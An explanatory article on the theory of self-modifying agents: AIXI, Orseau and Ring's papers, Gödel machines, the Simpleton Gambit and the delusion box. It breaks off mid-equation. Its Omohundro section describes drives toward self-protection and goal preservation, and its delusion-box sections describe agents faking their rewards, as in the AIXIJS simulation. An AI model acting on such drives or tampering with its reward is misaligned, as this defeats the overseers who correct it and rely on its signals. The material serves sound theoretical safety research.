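# Agents that can modify their own source code and memory: survival, self-optimisation and destruction by the environment

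## The standard model: an agent whose code and memory nothing can touch

A self-modifying agent is a program that chooses actions to pursue a goal and can also change its own code. Any program on a real computer could do this, because its instructions and data are stored physically in the machine. The program can overwrite them if it has access, and so can other programs, a human operator or a hardware fault. The theory of such agents concerns what an ideally rational agent would do with this access, and how it would act if its environment could also change its instructions and data.

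Laurent Orseau, then at AgroParisTech in Paris, and Mark Ring, of the Swiss research institute IDSIA, wrote the four central papers in this literature in 2011 and 2012. They started from AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfectly rational agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. In AIXI, nothing can touch the agent's program or memory. Orseau and Ring dropped that assumption piece by piece and worked out what changed.

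### Actions, observations and value

At each time step $t$, the agent sends an action $a_t$ and the environment returns an observation $o_t$; the pair is $ao_t$. The history $ao_{1:t}$ lists all pairs up to and including step $t$, and $ao_{<t}$ lists only those before step $t$. A policy is a rule that turns the history into the next action.

The environment is also a program, which outputs observations given the actions so far. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) takes these programs to be deterministic. This loses no generality, because a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic ones (Hutter, 2012, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*).

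The agent does not know which program $q$ it faces, so it starts with a prior weight $w_q$ between 0 and 1 for each. The weights add up to at most 1. (They may add up to less. An assignment of probabilities with such a shortfall is a semimeasure, and some later authors read the missing part as a chance of death.) After each observation the agent discards every program that would have output something else. The probability of a sequence of observations, given the actions, is the total weight of the programs that remain:

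$$\rho(o_{1:t} \mid a_{1:t}) = \sum_{q \in Q_t} w_q$$

Here $Q_t$ is the set of programs consistent with the history. The probability of the next observation alone, $\rho(o_t \mid ao_{<t}a_t)$, is the total weight of the programs that remain after it divided by the total weight of those that remained before it. The agent learns only by eliminating programs that are inconsistent with the history.

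Two more functions say what the agent wants. The utility function $u(ao_{1:t})$ gives each history a value between 0 and 1. The horizon function $\gamma_t$, also between 0 and 1, says how much utility at step $t$ counts; its sum over all steps must be finite, or the values of different futures could all be infinite and the agent could not compare them. The value of taking action $a_t$ after history $ao_{<t}$ is then

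$$V(ao_{<t}, a_t) = \sum_{o_t} \rho(o_t \mid ao_{<t}a_t)\Big[\gamma_t\, u(ao_{1:t}) + \max_{a_{t+1}} V(ao_{1:t}, a_{t+1})\Big]$$

The bracket gives the agent's value if it sees $o_t$, which is the weighted utility of this step plus the value of the best action at the next step, computed with the same equation. The sum averages the bracket over all possible observations, weighted by their probability. The agent takes the action with the highest $V$ and breaks ties by choosing the first action in a fixed alphabetical order. Such an agent is called a universal agent, and it is completely specified by $\rho$, $u$, $\gamma$ and the sets of actions and observations.

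### The prior, and why no computer can run AIXI

AIXI is the universal agent whose utility is a reward signal and whose prior favours simple environments. Hutter gives an environment program of length $\ell$ bits the prior weight $2^{-\ell}$, so ten extra bits reduce the weight by a factor of about a thousand. He presents this as Ockham's razor combined with Epicurus's advice to keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence.

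The prior measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs $x$ on a fixed reference machine. Changing the machine shifts all complexities by at most a constant. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short loop can print it. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, since it has no pattern that a shorter program could use. Orseau and Ring write the prior as $w_q = 2^{-K(q)}$, where $K(q)$ is the length of the shortest program equivalent to $q$. No algorithm computes $K$ in general, because confirming that a program is the shortest for $x$ requires knowing whether each shorter program will ever print $x$ or run forever, which is the halting problem.

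AIXI has the same problem, since its $\rho$ is a sum over all programs that reproduce the history. In 2012 Hutter described AIXI as limit-computable, which means that a computer could produce a series of provisional answers that eventually settles on the right one, though nobody could tell when it had settled. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that AIXI with an infinite horizon, as Hutter had originally defined it, is not even limit-computable. One reason is that two actions can have exactly equal value. Either action will then do, but finding out that the values are equal can take more than any finite computation. The other reason is that the original definition of value conditions on the agent's surviving forever. An agent is limit-computable if it accepts any action within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best and adds up utility step by step, as the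 equation above does.

Programmers have built rough approximations of the incomputable ideal. Hutter reports one that learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. But Orseau and Ring study the ideal itself. Ring and Orseau (2011) justify this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* by noting that only incomputable agents are guaranteed to find the optimal strategy. This makes them useful for finding the limits of computable agents, because a faster processor will not help with something that even unlimited computation cannot achieve.

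### One decision by hand

Suppose an agent can pull either of two levers, twice in total. Its only observation is the payment, which is also its reward. It considers two environments possible. In both, the left lever pays 0.5. The right lever pays 0 in the first environment, which has weight 0.6, and 1 in the second, which has weight 0.4. Both pulls count fully and nothing later counts, so $\gamma_1 = \gamma_2 = 1$ and $\gamma_t = 0$ for $t > 2$.

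If the agent pulls the left lever first, it gets a reward of 0.5 for certain and learns nothing, because both environments predict this reward. At the second pull, the left lever is worth 0.5 and the right lever $0.4 \times 1 = 0.4$, so the agent would pull left again. The value of starting left is therefore $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$.

Now the right lever. With probability 0.4 it pays 1, which eliminates the first environment, and the agent pulls right again for another 1. With probability 0.6 it pays 0, which eliminates the second environment, and the agent goes back to the left lever for 0.5. The value is

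$$0.4 \times (1 + 1) + 0.6 \times (0 + 0.5) = 1.1$$

The agent pulls the right-hand lever, although that lever has the lower expected payment on the first pull. It needs no added bonus for curiosity, because the maximum inside the bracket already accounts for what the agent will know at the next step.

But the result depends on the prior. Let $p$ be the weight of the second environment and $1-p$ that of the first. With two pulls, the agent tries the right lever only if $p$ is above 1/3. With $n$ pulls the threshold is $1/(n+1)$, which shrinks as $n$ grows but never reaches zero. Below the threshold the agent pulls left every time, and since the left lever gives the same reward in both environments, it never learns which one it is in. This toy example illustrates a real limitation, since Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI stops exploring in some environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*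 (2025) reviews such results and reports a worse one: a badly chosen universal prior can make AIXI follow an arbitrary policy forever, provided that the policy does not earn too little reward in the true environment. So "optimal" here means optimal under the agent's own prior, and the agent may still do poorly in its actual environment.

### Four things an agent might want

Hutter's agent maximises reward. Orseau and Ring kept the machinery and changed $u$, which gave them four agents to compare.

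- The **reinforcement-learning agent** receives a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, and its utility is a plain copy of it: $u(ao_{1:t}) = r_t$. AIXI is the special case with Hutter's prior.
- The **goal-seeking agent** has a goal written into its utility function. Its utility is 1 at the step when its observations satisfy the goal and 0 at every other step, and it can reach the goal only once. Its horizon function halves with each step, so it prefers to get there soon.
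- The **prediction-seeking agent** has utility 1 when the observation it receives is the one that $\rho$ made most probable, and 0 otherwise.
- The **knowledge-seeking agent** has utility $u(ao_{1:t}) = -\rho(o_{1:t} \mid a_{1:t})$. The more environments its observations rule out, the smaller $\rho$ becomes and the higher the utility.

The last formula is never positive, so it violates the requirement that utility lie between 0 and 1. Adding 1 brings it into range without changing the ranking of actions in an example like the one above.

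The prediction-seeker and the knowledge-seeker are easy to confuse, since both seem to want to understand the world. The levers separate them. Here are the values of each first pull, with $p$ at 0.4 and, for the goal-seeker, the goal "receive a payment of 1" and weights of 1 and 1/2 on the two steps:

| Agent | Left first | Right first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | 1.00 | 1.10 | right |
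| Goal-seeking | 0.20 | 0.40 | right |
| Prediction-seeking | 2.00 | 1.60 | left |
| Knowledge-seeking | −1.52 | −1.04 | right |

The prediction-seeker can predict the left lever's result perfectly, so it has no reason to pull the right one. The knowledge-seeker pulls the right lever at once because that is the only way to find out which of the two environments it is in. It would also do so at $p = 0.3$, where the reinforcement-learning agent keeps pulling the left one.

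Orseau and Ring often support their claims about these agents with what they call "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, judge that Orseau's work suggests a wide class of utility functions but does not develop it rigorously. They give a general treatment and prove that an optimal policy exists for any continuous utility function, roughly one for which events in the distant future make little difference. This gives the four agents above a firmer mathematical basis but does not change their behaviour.

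### What the equation takes for granted

The value equation contains four protections for the agent, and none of them appears as a stated assumption.

The first assumption is in the term $\max_{a_{t+1}}$, which stands for the agent's own next choice. The term is correct only if the same program chooses now and at the next step. In *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) identify this as the assumption they have to give up once an agent can rewrite itself.

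The second is in the argument $ao_{<t}$. The equation uses this symbol for both what really happened and the agent's memory of it, although the agent can consult only its memory. The equation also lets the record grow without limit.

In the standard model, computation uses no time or resources, and the environment pauses at every step until the agent finishes an infinite calculation. An actual machine built to this specification "would compute forever, never taking any action at all" (Orseau and Ring, 2012, *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*).

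The agent also cannot end, since every observation is followed by another step at which it evaluates its options and acts. This protection does not extend to the agent's body. In an interview, Muehlhauser's *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau observes that even a standard agent can foresee an anvil falling on its body. Its sensors and limbs belong to the environment, so it can predict that it will lose them and receive no further reward. It cannot represent damage to the process that makes the prediction. Orseau considers the standard model quite safe to use as long as the agent's skull is unbreakable and the brain inside neither ages nor reacts to drugs, heat or magnetic fields.

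Under these protections an agent never needs to act at random. If it chose randomly between two actions, its expected value would be an average of their values, which cannot exceed the larger one. In the lever example, any mixture of left and right is worth between 1 and 1.1. Leike and Hutter, whose policies are all deterministic, note that an optimal policy exists for every environment in Hutter's class, given bounded rewards, a horizon function with a finite sum, and finitely many actions and observations. Once the environment can write to the agent's memory, a deterministic policy is no longer always among the best.

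An agent's inputs are the observations arriving now, its memory is its record of past actions and observations, and its code is the program that turns that record into an action. Someone might alter any of the three. Suppose a robot controls the heating in a house. Holding a match to its thermometer alters an input, but its temperature log still accurately records what the thermometer showed. Editing yesterday's entries in the log alters its memory, so the robot applies a sound rule to events that never happened. Replacing the program that decides when to switch on the boiler alters its code, and may make its decisions worthless even if the log is accurate.

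It also matters whether the agent or its environment makes the changes. An agent that tampers with its own inputs does not break the standard model, which protects only memory and code. Ring and Orseau give their agents a "delusion box", a device that alters observations as the agent instructs before the agent receives them, and they treat a world with such a box as an ordinary environment with one unusual property. In the first 2011 paper, the agent can rewrite its code and the environment can read it; in the second, the environment can also write to the code. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* keeps the code fixed but lets the environment alter the memory, which the agent can influence only through its actions on the environment. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* exposes both code and memory to the environment, then has the environment perform the agent's computation as well.

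## 2003 to 2011: The first accounts of agents that rewrite their own program

Before Orseau and Ring studied programs with access to their own code, Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a machine that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite would be beneficial. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed formulas that refer to themselves.

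### The Gödel machine

The machine is an ordinary computer of limited speed that runs only once, executing one elementary instruction after another. Its initial software has two parts. One deals with the environment and can be any existing learning algorithm, even a poor one. The other is a proof searcher, which looks for better software. Both parts share the same computing time, so searching leaves less time for dealing with the environment.

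The designer also supplies a utility function, typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life, and axioms from which the searcher can reason. Some axioms describe the hardware, for example how each instruction changes the contents of storage. Others specify rewards and costs, such as a rule that total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain input arrives. Further axioms encode what the designer knows about the environment and describe the initial software, including the searcher.

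The search for a rewrite then runs as follows.

1. The searcher runs a small program called a proof technique, which writes a proof line by line. Only six instructions can change the proof. One of them appends an axiom, and another applies a rule of inference to two earlier lines, so no line can appear that does not follow from the axioms.
2. The proof technique can also write a candidate replacement for the machine's software into a reserved place in storage. Schmidhuber calls this candidate *switchprog*.
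3. A further instruction checks whether the last line of the proof is the "target theorem", which states that running switchprog now gives higher utility than leaving the software as it is.
4. If it is, the machine runs switchprog, which may overwrite everything, including the searcher. If not, the search continues.

The searcher tests programs that write proofs, because a short program can sometimes write a long proof quickly. Listing all proofs in order of length would take time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof sought.

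Schmidhuber claims that every rewrite made in this way is globally optimal. The claim depends on comparing each rewrite with "leaving the software as it is", an option whose value includes all the better rewrites the software would find later if it kept searching. Suppose a machine has 100 hours left and earns 10 units an hour. It has found a rewrite that earns 12 an hour but erases the searcher, which would otherwise find a rewrite that earns 20 within an hour. Leaving the software alone is worth $10 + 99 \times 20 = 1{,}990$ units, and switching is worth $100 \times 12 = 1{,}200$. The target theorem is therefore false, and a machine with sound axioms will not prove it, even though the rewrite earns more per hour than the present software. A variant of the rewrite that keeps the searcher running on the same schedule is worth $12 + 99 \times 20 = 1{,}992$. If the machine can prove this, it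 switches.

Erasing the searcher can still be the right move if no remaining improvement is worth the time it takes to find. The first formal account of self-modification allowed this, even though the machine would give up its ability to improve itself. Schmidhuber's 2007 survey, *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI*, explicitly counts rewrites that destroy the proof searcher among those that can be globally optimal.

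"Optimal" is relative to the axioms, the available resources and the initial search procedure. By Gödel's theorem, any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even a machine with unlimited computation must ignore improvements it cannot prove useful. In some environments it never proves a target theorem, so it never changes its initial software. This does not trouble Schmidhuber, who argues that humans cannot do much either where no proof exists.

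In a 2013 interview with Muehlhauser, Orseau called the Gödel machine a very nice design but said it was not formalised well enough to tell whether and how it really works. Schmidhuber specifies the instructions and the kinds of axiom for one example machine, but its designer must still find axioms strong enough to determine how much reward a rewrite will bring in a world that the machine only partly knows.

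Orseau also objected that the search would take too long. He compared it with Levin search, which lists programs and runs each one to see whether it outputs the desired result. Levin search takes exponential time and is already impractical, even though running each candidate is quick. A Gödel machine has to search for a proof for every candidate, which Orseau very roughly estimated would increase the time from exponential to double-exponential. Proving that an improvement will come at some unknown future step is harder still. He thought that allowing only simple proofs, such as a simulation of the future up to a fixed horizon, might help, but remarked that the result would look much like an approximation of AIXI.

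Programmers routinely adopt changes that they have tested but cannot prove useful, and recent systems do the same. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, a language model proposes changes to the code of a programming agent. The system tests each new version on programming tasks and keeps an archive of working versions to build on. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor from the same year, selects which version to develop further based on the test results of each version's descendants.

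### Why almost any goal favours self-improvement and self-protection

A Gödel machine rewrites itself because its designer built it to look for rewrites. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Stephen Omohundro of Self-Aware Systems in Palo Alto argued that a sufficiently advanced machine would tend to rewrite itself even if it wasn't built to, unless its designers explicitly counteracted the tendency. He called tendencies of this kind "drives".

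A machine whose only goal is to translate as many books as possible has a reason to study how it works and improve itself, because faster code would translate more books. Some rewrites will make it faster but less accurate, and to choose among them it needs a measure of how much accuracy a given gain in speed is worth. Omohundro concludes that self-improving systems will clarify their goals, express them as a utility function, and behave almost like the rational agents of economics.

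The machine could also change its goal, for example to writing poetry. The new machine might do well by its own standard, but it would translate fewer books. Since the present machine's goal is to translate books, it has reason to avoid the change. Everitt and colleagues (2016) explain in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's future versions pursue it too. For the same reason, the machine should protect whatever measures its success. If someone could corrupt its count of translated books, it might stop work too early. Omohundro adds a drive to self-protection, since a wrecked machine translates nothing, and drives to acquire resources and use them efficiently.

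Omohundro's argument for each of these drives rests on premises that he does not establish. He attributes the drives to systems of any design, but his argument covers only systems that seek goals and choose their actions by the expected results. The machine must also be able to foresee what a change to its code will do, and it must judge the change by its current goal rather than the goal it would have afterwards. Without that last premise, a change that produced the poetry-writing machine would look very good, because the machine would find its new goal easy to satisfy. The later proofs by Everitt and colleagues depend on these same two conditions, foresight and the use of the current utility function.

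The conclusions also have exceptions. Omohundro discusses unusual systems that would want to change their utility functions. *Basic AI drives*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, adds the case of two AIs with the same goal, where the weaker one may destroy itself so that the stronger can take over. A machine with the goal of being as unintelligent as possible would not improve itself either. In Omohundro's argument, self-protection is a means to the goal, so an agent like the weaker AI will drop it when some other means works better.

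### Code as one of the agent's outputs

In *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents*, Orseau and Ring turned AIXI into an agent that can rewrite itself, which gave them an equation for calculating when an agent should keep its code. Omohundro had given no such equation.

They divide the agent into a real part and a fictional part. The real part is its code, a text of limited length, which they expect to be some tens of kilobytes. The fictional part is an oracle outside the world that can run any code instantly, even if the computation is infinite. At step $t$, the oracle runs the current code $c_{t-1}$ on the history and outputs a pair $\langle a_t, c_t\rangle$, where $a_t$ is an action and $c_t$ is the code it will run at the next step. To stay the same, the agent outputs a copy of its code. If the code produces no valid output, the agent takes a default action and keeps its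 current code.

Since the next choice belongs to whatever code the agent outputs now, Orseau and Ring replace the maximum in the standard value equation with the choice that the new code would make:

$$V(ao_{<t}, \langle a_t, c_t\rangle) = \sum_{o_t} \rho(o_t \mid ao_{<t}a_t)\Big[\gamma_t\, u(ao_{1:t}) + V\big(ao_{1:t},\, c_t(ao_{1:t})\big)\Big]$$

Here $c_t(ao_{1:t})$ is the pair of action and code that the new code would output after seeing $o_t$. The agent compares all possible pairs and chooses the one with the highest value. It uses its present $\rho$, $u$ and $\gamma$ to evaluate every step, even those at which a very different program would be running. This builds in the premise that Omohundro needed, that the agent always judges its successors by its current utility function.

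Suppose first that only the agent can see its code. Orseau and Ring argue that such an agent is optimal by its own standards and will never make itself worse. If a better program exists that is short enough for the agent to consider, the agent will find that it has a higher value and can switch to it. But the agent may never need to rewrite its code, because it can work out what the better program would do and do the same. In the earlier example, an agent that does best by always pulling the left lever can do so without becoming a program that can do nothing else. It would gain nothing from the change and could no longer switch levers if the right one turned out to be better.

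This seems to contradict Schmidhuber and Omohundro, who both expect machines to rewrite themselves. The conclusions differ because the oracle runs every program instantly, so faster code gives no advantage. Without an oracle, a Gödel machine gains from a rewrite largely because better code uses less time, and the book-translating machine also benefits from being faster.

Orseau and Ring then let the environment read the agent's code, but not write it. The environment receives the whole pair $\langle a_t, c_t\rangle$, so the observations and rewards it returns can depend on which program the agent is running as well as on what the agent does. Imitating another program is therefore no longer a substitute for self-modification. For instance, a lender that inspects source code could refuse money to any trading program capable of defaulting, even one that would in fact repay, but lend to a program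 that had deleted its own ability to default.

Read access therefore gives the agent a reason to rewrite itself even when it would gain no speed, and some of the rewrites are fatal. The extreme case is the simpleton, a program that takes action 0 whatever the history and outputs its own code again. An agent that turns itself into a simpleton can never turn back, because the simpleton never outputs any other code and the environment cannot write code for it. Ring and Orseau describe this as the way mortality entered their theory, in which an agent is mortal if it can change its code so that it can no longer optimise its utility function. After the agent's death, the oracle keeps running the code, and actions and observations continue, but the code no longer compares possible actions.

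### The Simpleton Gambit

Orseau and Ring use a story to ask whether a rational agent would ever do this to itself. A famous scientist whom you trust completely offers you an operation that will make you happy, all-knowing or immortal for ever, but also as intelligent as a stone. The operation has a small chance of going wrong. Orseau and Ring call this offer the Simpleton Gambit. In the formal version, the environment offers the agent very high utility from then on if it replaces its code with a simpleton's.

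An agent that knows its environment accepts whenever the offer is genuine and pays more than it would otherwise get. An agent that is still learning has to weigh the chance of a fraud. Let $p$ be the share of its belief that goes to the environment in which the offer is genuine. In that environment a simpleton receives a reward of 1 at every step, and an agent that refuses continues to receive its ordinary reward, which averages $\bar r$. The reinforcement-learning agent looks $m$ steps ahead and counts all of them equally. Accepting is worth at least $mp$, since a deceived simpleton can do no worse than receive 0. Refusing is worth at most $m(1-p) + m\bar r p$, since no other environment can pay more than 1 per step. The agent is therefore sure to accept when

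$$p > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

Orseau and Ring consider this easy to satisfy unless $\bar r$ is close to 1. With an ordinary reward of 0.5, however, the agent must be two-thirds sure that the offer is genuine, which is a lot to ask of so strange an offer. The bound is this high because it assumes that refusing a fraudulent offer would bring perfect reward ever after. If refusing brings the ordinary reward $r$ whether the offer is genuine or not, a lower belief is enough. Let $R$ be the reward on offer and $s$ the reward that a deceived simpleton would receive per step. Accepting then pays when $pR + (1-p)s > r$, or

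$$p > \frac{r-s}{R-s}$$

With $R = 1$ and $s = 0$, the two calculations give these thresholds:

| Ordinary reward forgone | Belief at which the agent is sure to accept (Orseau and Ring) | Belief at which accepting pays if refusal always brings the ordinary reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

An agent that does badly has little to lose and accepts on weak evidence. The threshold also depends on the reward from the simpleton's one action. If a deceived simpleton received 0.3 per step, an agent with an ordinary reward of 0.5 would accept at a belief of about 0.29. If the simpleton's fixed action were pulling the left lever, which gives 0.5 in any case, the agent would lose nothing by being deceived.

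LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* points out, however, that an agent which wrongly believes it faces the gambit ends up with a very low payoff, because it can no longer act. Suppose the agent looks 1,000 steps ahead, ordinarily receives a reward of 0.5 per step, and is 60% sure the offer is real. Accepting has an expected value of 600 and refusing 500, so it accepts if it must decide at once. There is then a 40% chance that it gets nothing, when refusing would have earned it 500. Any learning agent would notice from the missing reward that something had gone wrong, but a simpleton takes action 0 regardless.

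An agent that refuses a genuine offer also loses 500 in reward over the 1,000 steps, but it keeps its code and may be able to accept later. Suppose the offer stays open and the agent can find out whether it is genuine by investigating for 100 steps. The agent earns 50 during the investigation. With probability 0.6 it then accepts and earns 900, and with probability 0.4 it refuses and earns 450. The total is $50 + 540 + 180 = 770$, which is better than accepting now. The value equation includes this benefit because it counts the agent's later choices as part of the value of keeping its code. Orseau and Ring's bound omits it, since it compares accepting now with receiving the ordinary reward permanently. An agent that can investigate will therefore keep refusing for longer than the bound implies. But investigation helps only if the agent can distinguish a fraud from a genuine offer before accepting.

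### Judging an agent that has destroyed itself

The gambit also undermines the usual test of a learning agent. Hutter compares the learner's action at each step with the action that a fully informed agent would take after the same history, and calls the learner asymptotically optimal if its share of mistakes tends to zero. Here the history includes the agent's code, so if the learner makes itself a simpleton at the first step, the informed agent must do the same to share its history. Both then take action 0 for ever, so the learner makes no further mistakes by this measure and counts as asymptotically optimal.

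Orseau and Ring looked for a replacement, but every candidate had problems. They settled for an informal rule that compares the learner with an informed agent that takes the same actions but does not modify itself. A learner that has ruined its code is therefore responsible for all its later mistakes. Under this rule, no reinforcement-learning agent is optimal in every environment. An agent that always refuses the gambit does badly where the offer is genuine, and for any agent that ever accepts it, there is an environment in which the offer was a trap.

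### How the other agents respond

For each of the other three agents, Orseau and Ring construct an environment that tempts the agent with what its utility function measures, rather than with reward.

The goal-seeking agent accepts the modification if it can reach its goal only as a simpleton, which may not be possible for every goal. The agent first tries other ways to reach the goal. As these fail, it rules out the environments in which they would have worked, and it accepts once its belief in the environment that requires the modification exceeds one half. This threshold is the reinforcement learner's bound with $\bar r = 0$, because an agent that cannot reach its goal without the modification loses nothing by accepting it. What the simpleton does afterwards does not matter, since the agent can reach its goal only once.

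The goal-seeker is even more willing to accept than this suggests, because its weights halve at every step. A guaranteed route to the goal that takes ten steps longer is worth only $2^{-10}$, or about a thousandth, as much as reaching it at once. If the gambit offers the goal immediately, the agent would prefer it to that route whenever it believes the gambit will work with probability above about 0.001.

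For the prediction-seeking agent, the environment becomes easy to predict if the agent turns itself into a simpleton and stays highly complex otherwise. An agent that knows this from the start accepts immediately. Orseau and Ring could not decide whether a learning agent would, because it can become a near-perfect predictor without doing so. If there are only two possible observations, each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining prior weight. In an environment with prior weight $2^{-100}$, the agent can therefore make at most 100 mistakes in its life, and the gambit can prevent no more than those. The agent must also know its environment well before it can be confident that the offer is genuine, and by then it may have made most of its mistakes.

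The knowledge-seeking agent accepts the offer to become a simpleton because doing so could give it new information. Its environment produces complex observations if the agent becomes a simpleton and very simple ones if it does not. The agent runs every other experiment first. Eventually the environments it has not ruled out agree about everything that could happen while it keeps its code, and differ only about what would happen if it changed its code. Modifying itself is then the only informative experiment left. For example, if eight such environments remain, each with weight 0.01, the agent's utility stays at $-0.08$ for as long as it keeps its code. The observations that follow self-modification might rule out seven of them and raise its utility to $-0.01$. The simpleton cannot understand these observations, but this does not affect the calculation, because the utility function measures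 only what the history rules out.

Orseau and Ring suspect that sufficiently complex agents will choose the gambit, and that agents with simpler behaviour are harder to pressure. They base this broad claim on only a handful of agents and informal arguments. Each argument also uses an environment designed to suit the agent, so it shows that a suitable offer exists but not how likely the agent is to meet one. The arguments do show that an agent may destroy its own ability to choose without making a reasoning error or changing what it values.

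They found that the gambit cannot be offered to the survival agent, whose utility is 1 when its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. The gambit would have to promise the highest utility in return for new code, which is a contradiction because new code gives this agent a utility of 0. As long as the environment can only read its code, the agent is safe and need only output the same code at every step, but it loses this safety once the environment can also write to the code.

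## 2011: When the environment can rewrite the agent, reward-seeking becomes survival

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau let the environment write to the agent's code and gave the agent control over its own observations. Their main result, which depends on both changes, is that an agent that can give itself any reward but can lose its code acts as if its only aim were to keep that code.

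### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau give the example of a robot that is rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles. It soon discovers that turning in circles is the best strategy, a shortcut its designers did not intend. An agent that can alter its own observations has a shortcut to almost any goal, which Ring and Orseau model with the delusion box. They divide the environment into an inner environment, which is the world proper, and a box through which every observation must pass.

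1. The agent outputs an action with two parts, $a_t = \langle d_t, e_t\rangle$. The part $e_t$ acts on the inner environment, and $d_t$ is a program for the box.
2. The inner environment responds to $e_t$ with a raw observation.
3. The box runs $d_t$ on the raw observation and passes the result to the agent as $o_t$.

At the start the box runs a program that changes nothing. The inner environment cannot read $d_t$, so it cannot penalise the agent for using the box. The agent has to discover by experiment that its actions have two parts. Ring and Orseau assume that it has already explored enough to be sufficiently confident that the box exists for their arguments to hold.

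The box stands for any kind of tampering with inputs. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) recasts it as a "self-delusion function", which turns the real reward into the reward that the agent observes. If the agent rigs its sensor to always report 1, the function is constant. The usual name for this behaviour, "wireheading", recalls experiments from the 1950s in which rats could stimulate their own brains' reward circuits. According to LessWrong's *Delusion Box*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and so would not learn what its users meant to teach it.

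### What each agent does with the box

The reinforcement-learning agent, or reward-seeker, can program the box to replace every reward with 1, the maximum. Let $P(DB)$ be its belief that the box exists, and $\bar r$ the average reward per step that it expects if it leaves the box alone. The comparison works as it did for the Simpleton Gambit, with belief in the box in place of belief in the offer. Using the box is worth at least $P(DB)$ per step and leaving it alone at most $P(DB)\,\bar r + 1 - P(DB)$, so the agent is sure to use the box when

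$$P(DB) > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

As before, this is about 0.67 for $\bar r = 0.5$ and 0.91 for $\bar r = 0.9$.

But the bound overstates the belief the agent needs by much more than it did for the gambit, because the agent can try the box for one step and stop if nothing happens. Suppose the agent looks 1,000 steps ahead, loses one step's reward if the test fails, and can use the box from then on if it succeeds. Testing is then worthwhile if $P(DB)$ exceeds $\bar r/(1000 - 999\bar r)$. This threshold is about 0.001 for an ordinary reward of 0.5 and 0.009 for one of 0.9.

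Ring and Orseau add that a Gödel machine's proof requirement would not prevent this. If the machine's utility is its total reward, using the box raises its utility, and a proof could establish that.

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2017) showed the behaviour in a small simulation. A computable variant of AIXI searched a grid of tiles for one that dispensed reward. Another tile let the agent modify itself so that everything it observed carried maximum reward. The agent planned six steps ahead. It searched normally until the self-modification tile was within that range, then went straight to it. Afterwards, every action gave the same reward, and the agent did nothing useful.

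The goal-seeking agent also uses the box, because its utility depends only on its observations and a faked observation counts as much as a real one. Let $k$ be the length of the shortest sequence of observations that satisfies its goal, and $l$ the number of steps it needs to reach the goal by acting on the world. The agent's weights halve at each step, so using the box is worth at least $P(DB) \times 2^{-k}$ and acting on the world is worth at most $2^{-l}$. The agent therefore uses the box if $P(DB) > 2^{k-l}$. If faking takes three steps and acting on the world takes ten, any belief above 1/128 is enough. If both take equally long, $P(DB)$ would have to exceed 1, which is impossible, so the argument no longer shows that the agent will use the box.

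The prediction-seeking agent can make its observations predictable by programming the box to output a fixed sequence, without first understanding the world. With two possible observations, it might make 100 errors before identifying a true environment of weight $2^{-100}$, as in the gambit. But if all environments containing a box have a combined weight of $2^{-10}$, it needs only about 10 errors to conclude that there is a box, and it does not go on to identify the true environment.

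The knowledge-seeking agent gains little from the delusion box. The environments with a box again have a combined weight of $2^{-10}$, or about 0.001. If the agent replaces its observations with a sequence of its own, it can eliminate at most the environments without a box, so its utility, $-\rho$, cannot rise above about $-0.001$. It can get much closer to zero by observing the inner environment, because real observations also eliminate false hypotheses about the world behind the box. Ring and Orseau conclude that the agent "will not consistently use the delusion box", so it may still experiment with the box occasionally. They argue this only for a version of the agent that already knows its environment and chooses the actions from which a learner would learn most, but they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

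Orseau's simpler explanation to Muehlhauser was that an agent cannot put new knowledge into its environment, because it already knows what it would put there. He thought knowledge might be the only non-trivial thing an agent could want but not fake. Other theorists soon proposed more utility functions that resist self-deception.

Of the three agents that use the box, only the reward-seeker still sees the world, because it need only replace the reward in each observation and can leave the rest as it is. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker generally have to overwrite the entire observation, so they can no longer see the world. This does them no harm as long as nothing can change their code.

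### An agent that can only propose its next code

Ring and Orseau then moved the agent's code into the inner environment, where the environment can read, change or delete it. An oracle of unlimited speed still executes the code from outside. The agent's action now has three parts, $a_t = \langle d_t, e_t, c'_t\rangle$, where $c'_t$ is the code the agent proposes to run next. The observation has two parts, $o_t = \langle x_t, c_t\rangle$, where $x_t$ is the output of the box and $c_t$ is the code that will run next. The environment may return the proposed code or different code, and the box has no influence over which.

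The original code $c_0$ picks the action with the highest value, and the value is

$$V(ao_{<t}, a_t) = \sum_{o_t = \langle x_t, c_t\rangle} \rho(o_t \mid ao_{<t}a_t)\Big[\gamma_t\, u(ao_{1:t}) + V\big(ao_{1:t},\, c_t(ao_{1:t})\big)\Big]$$

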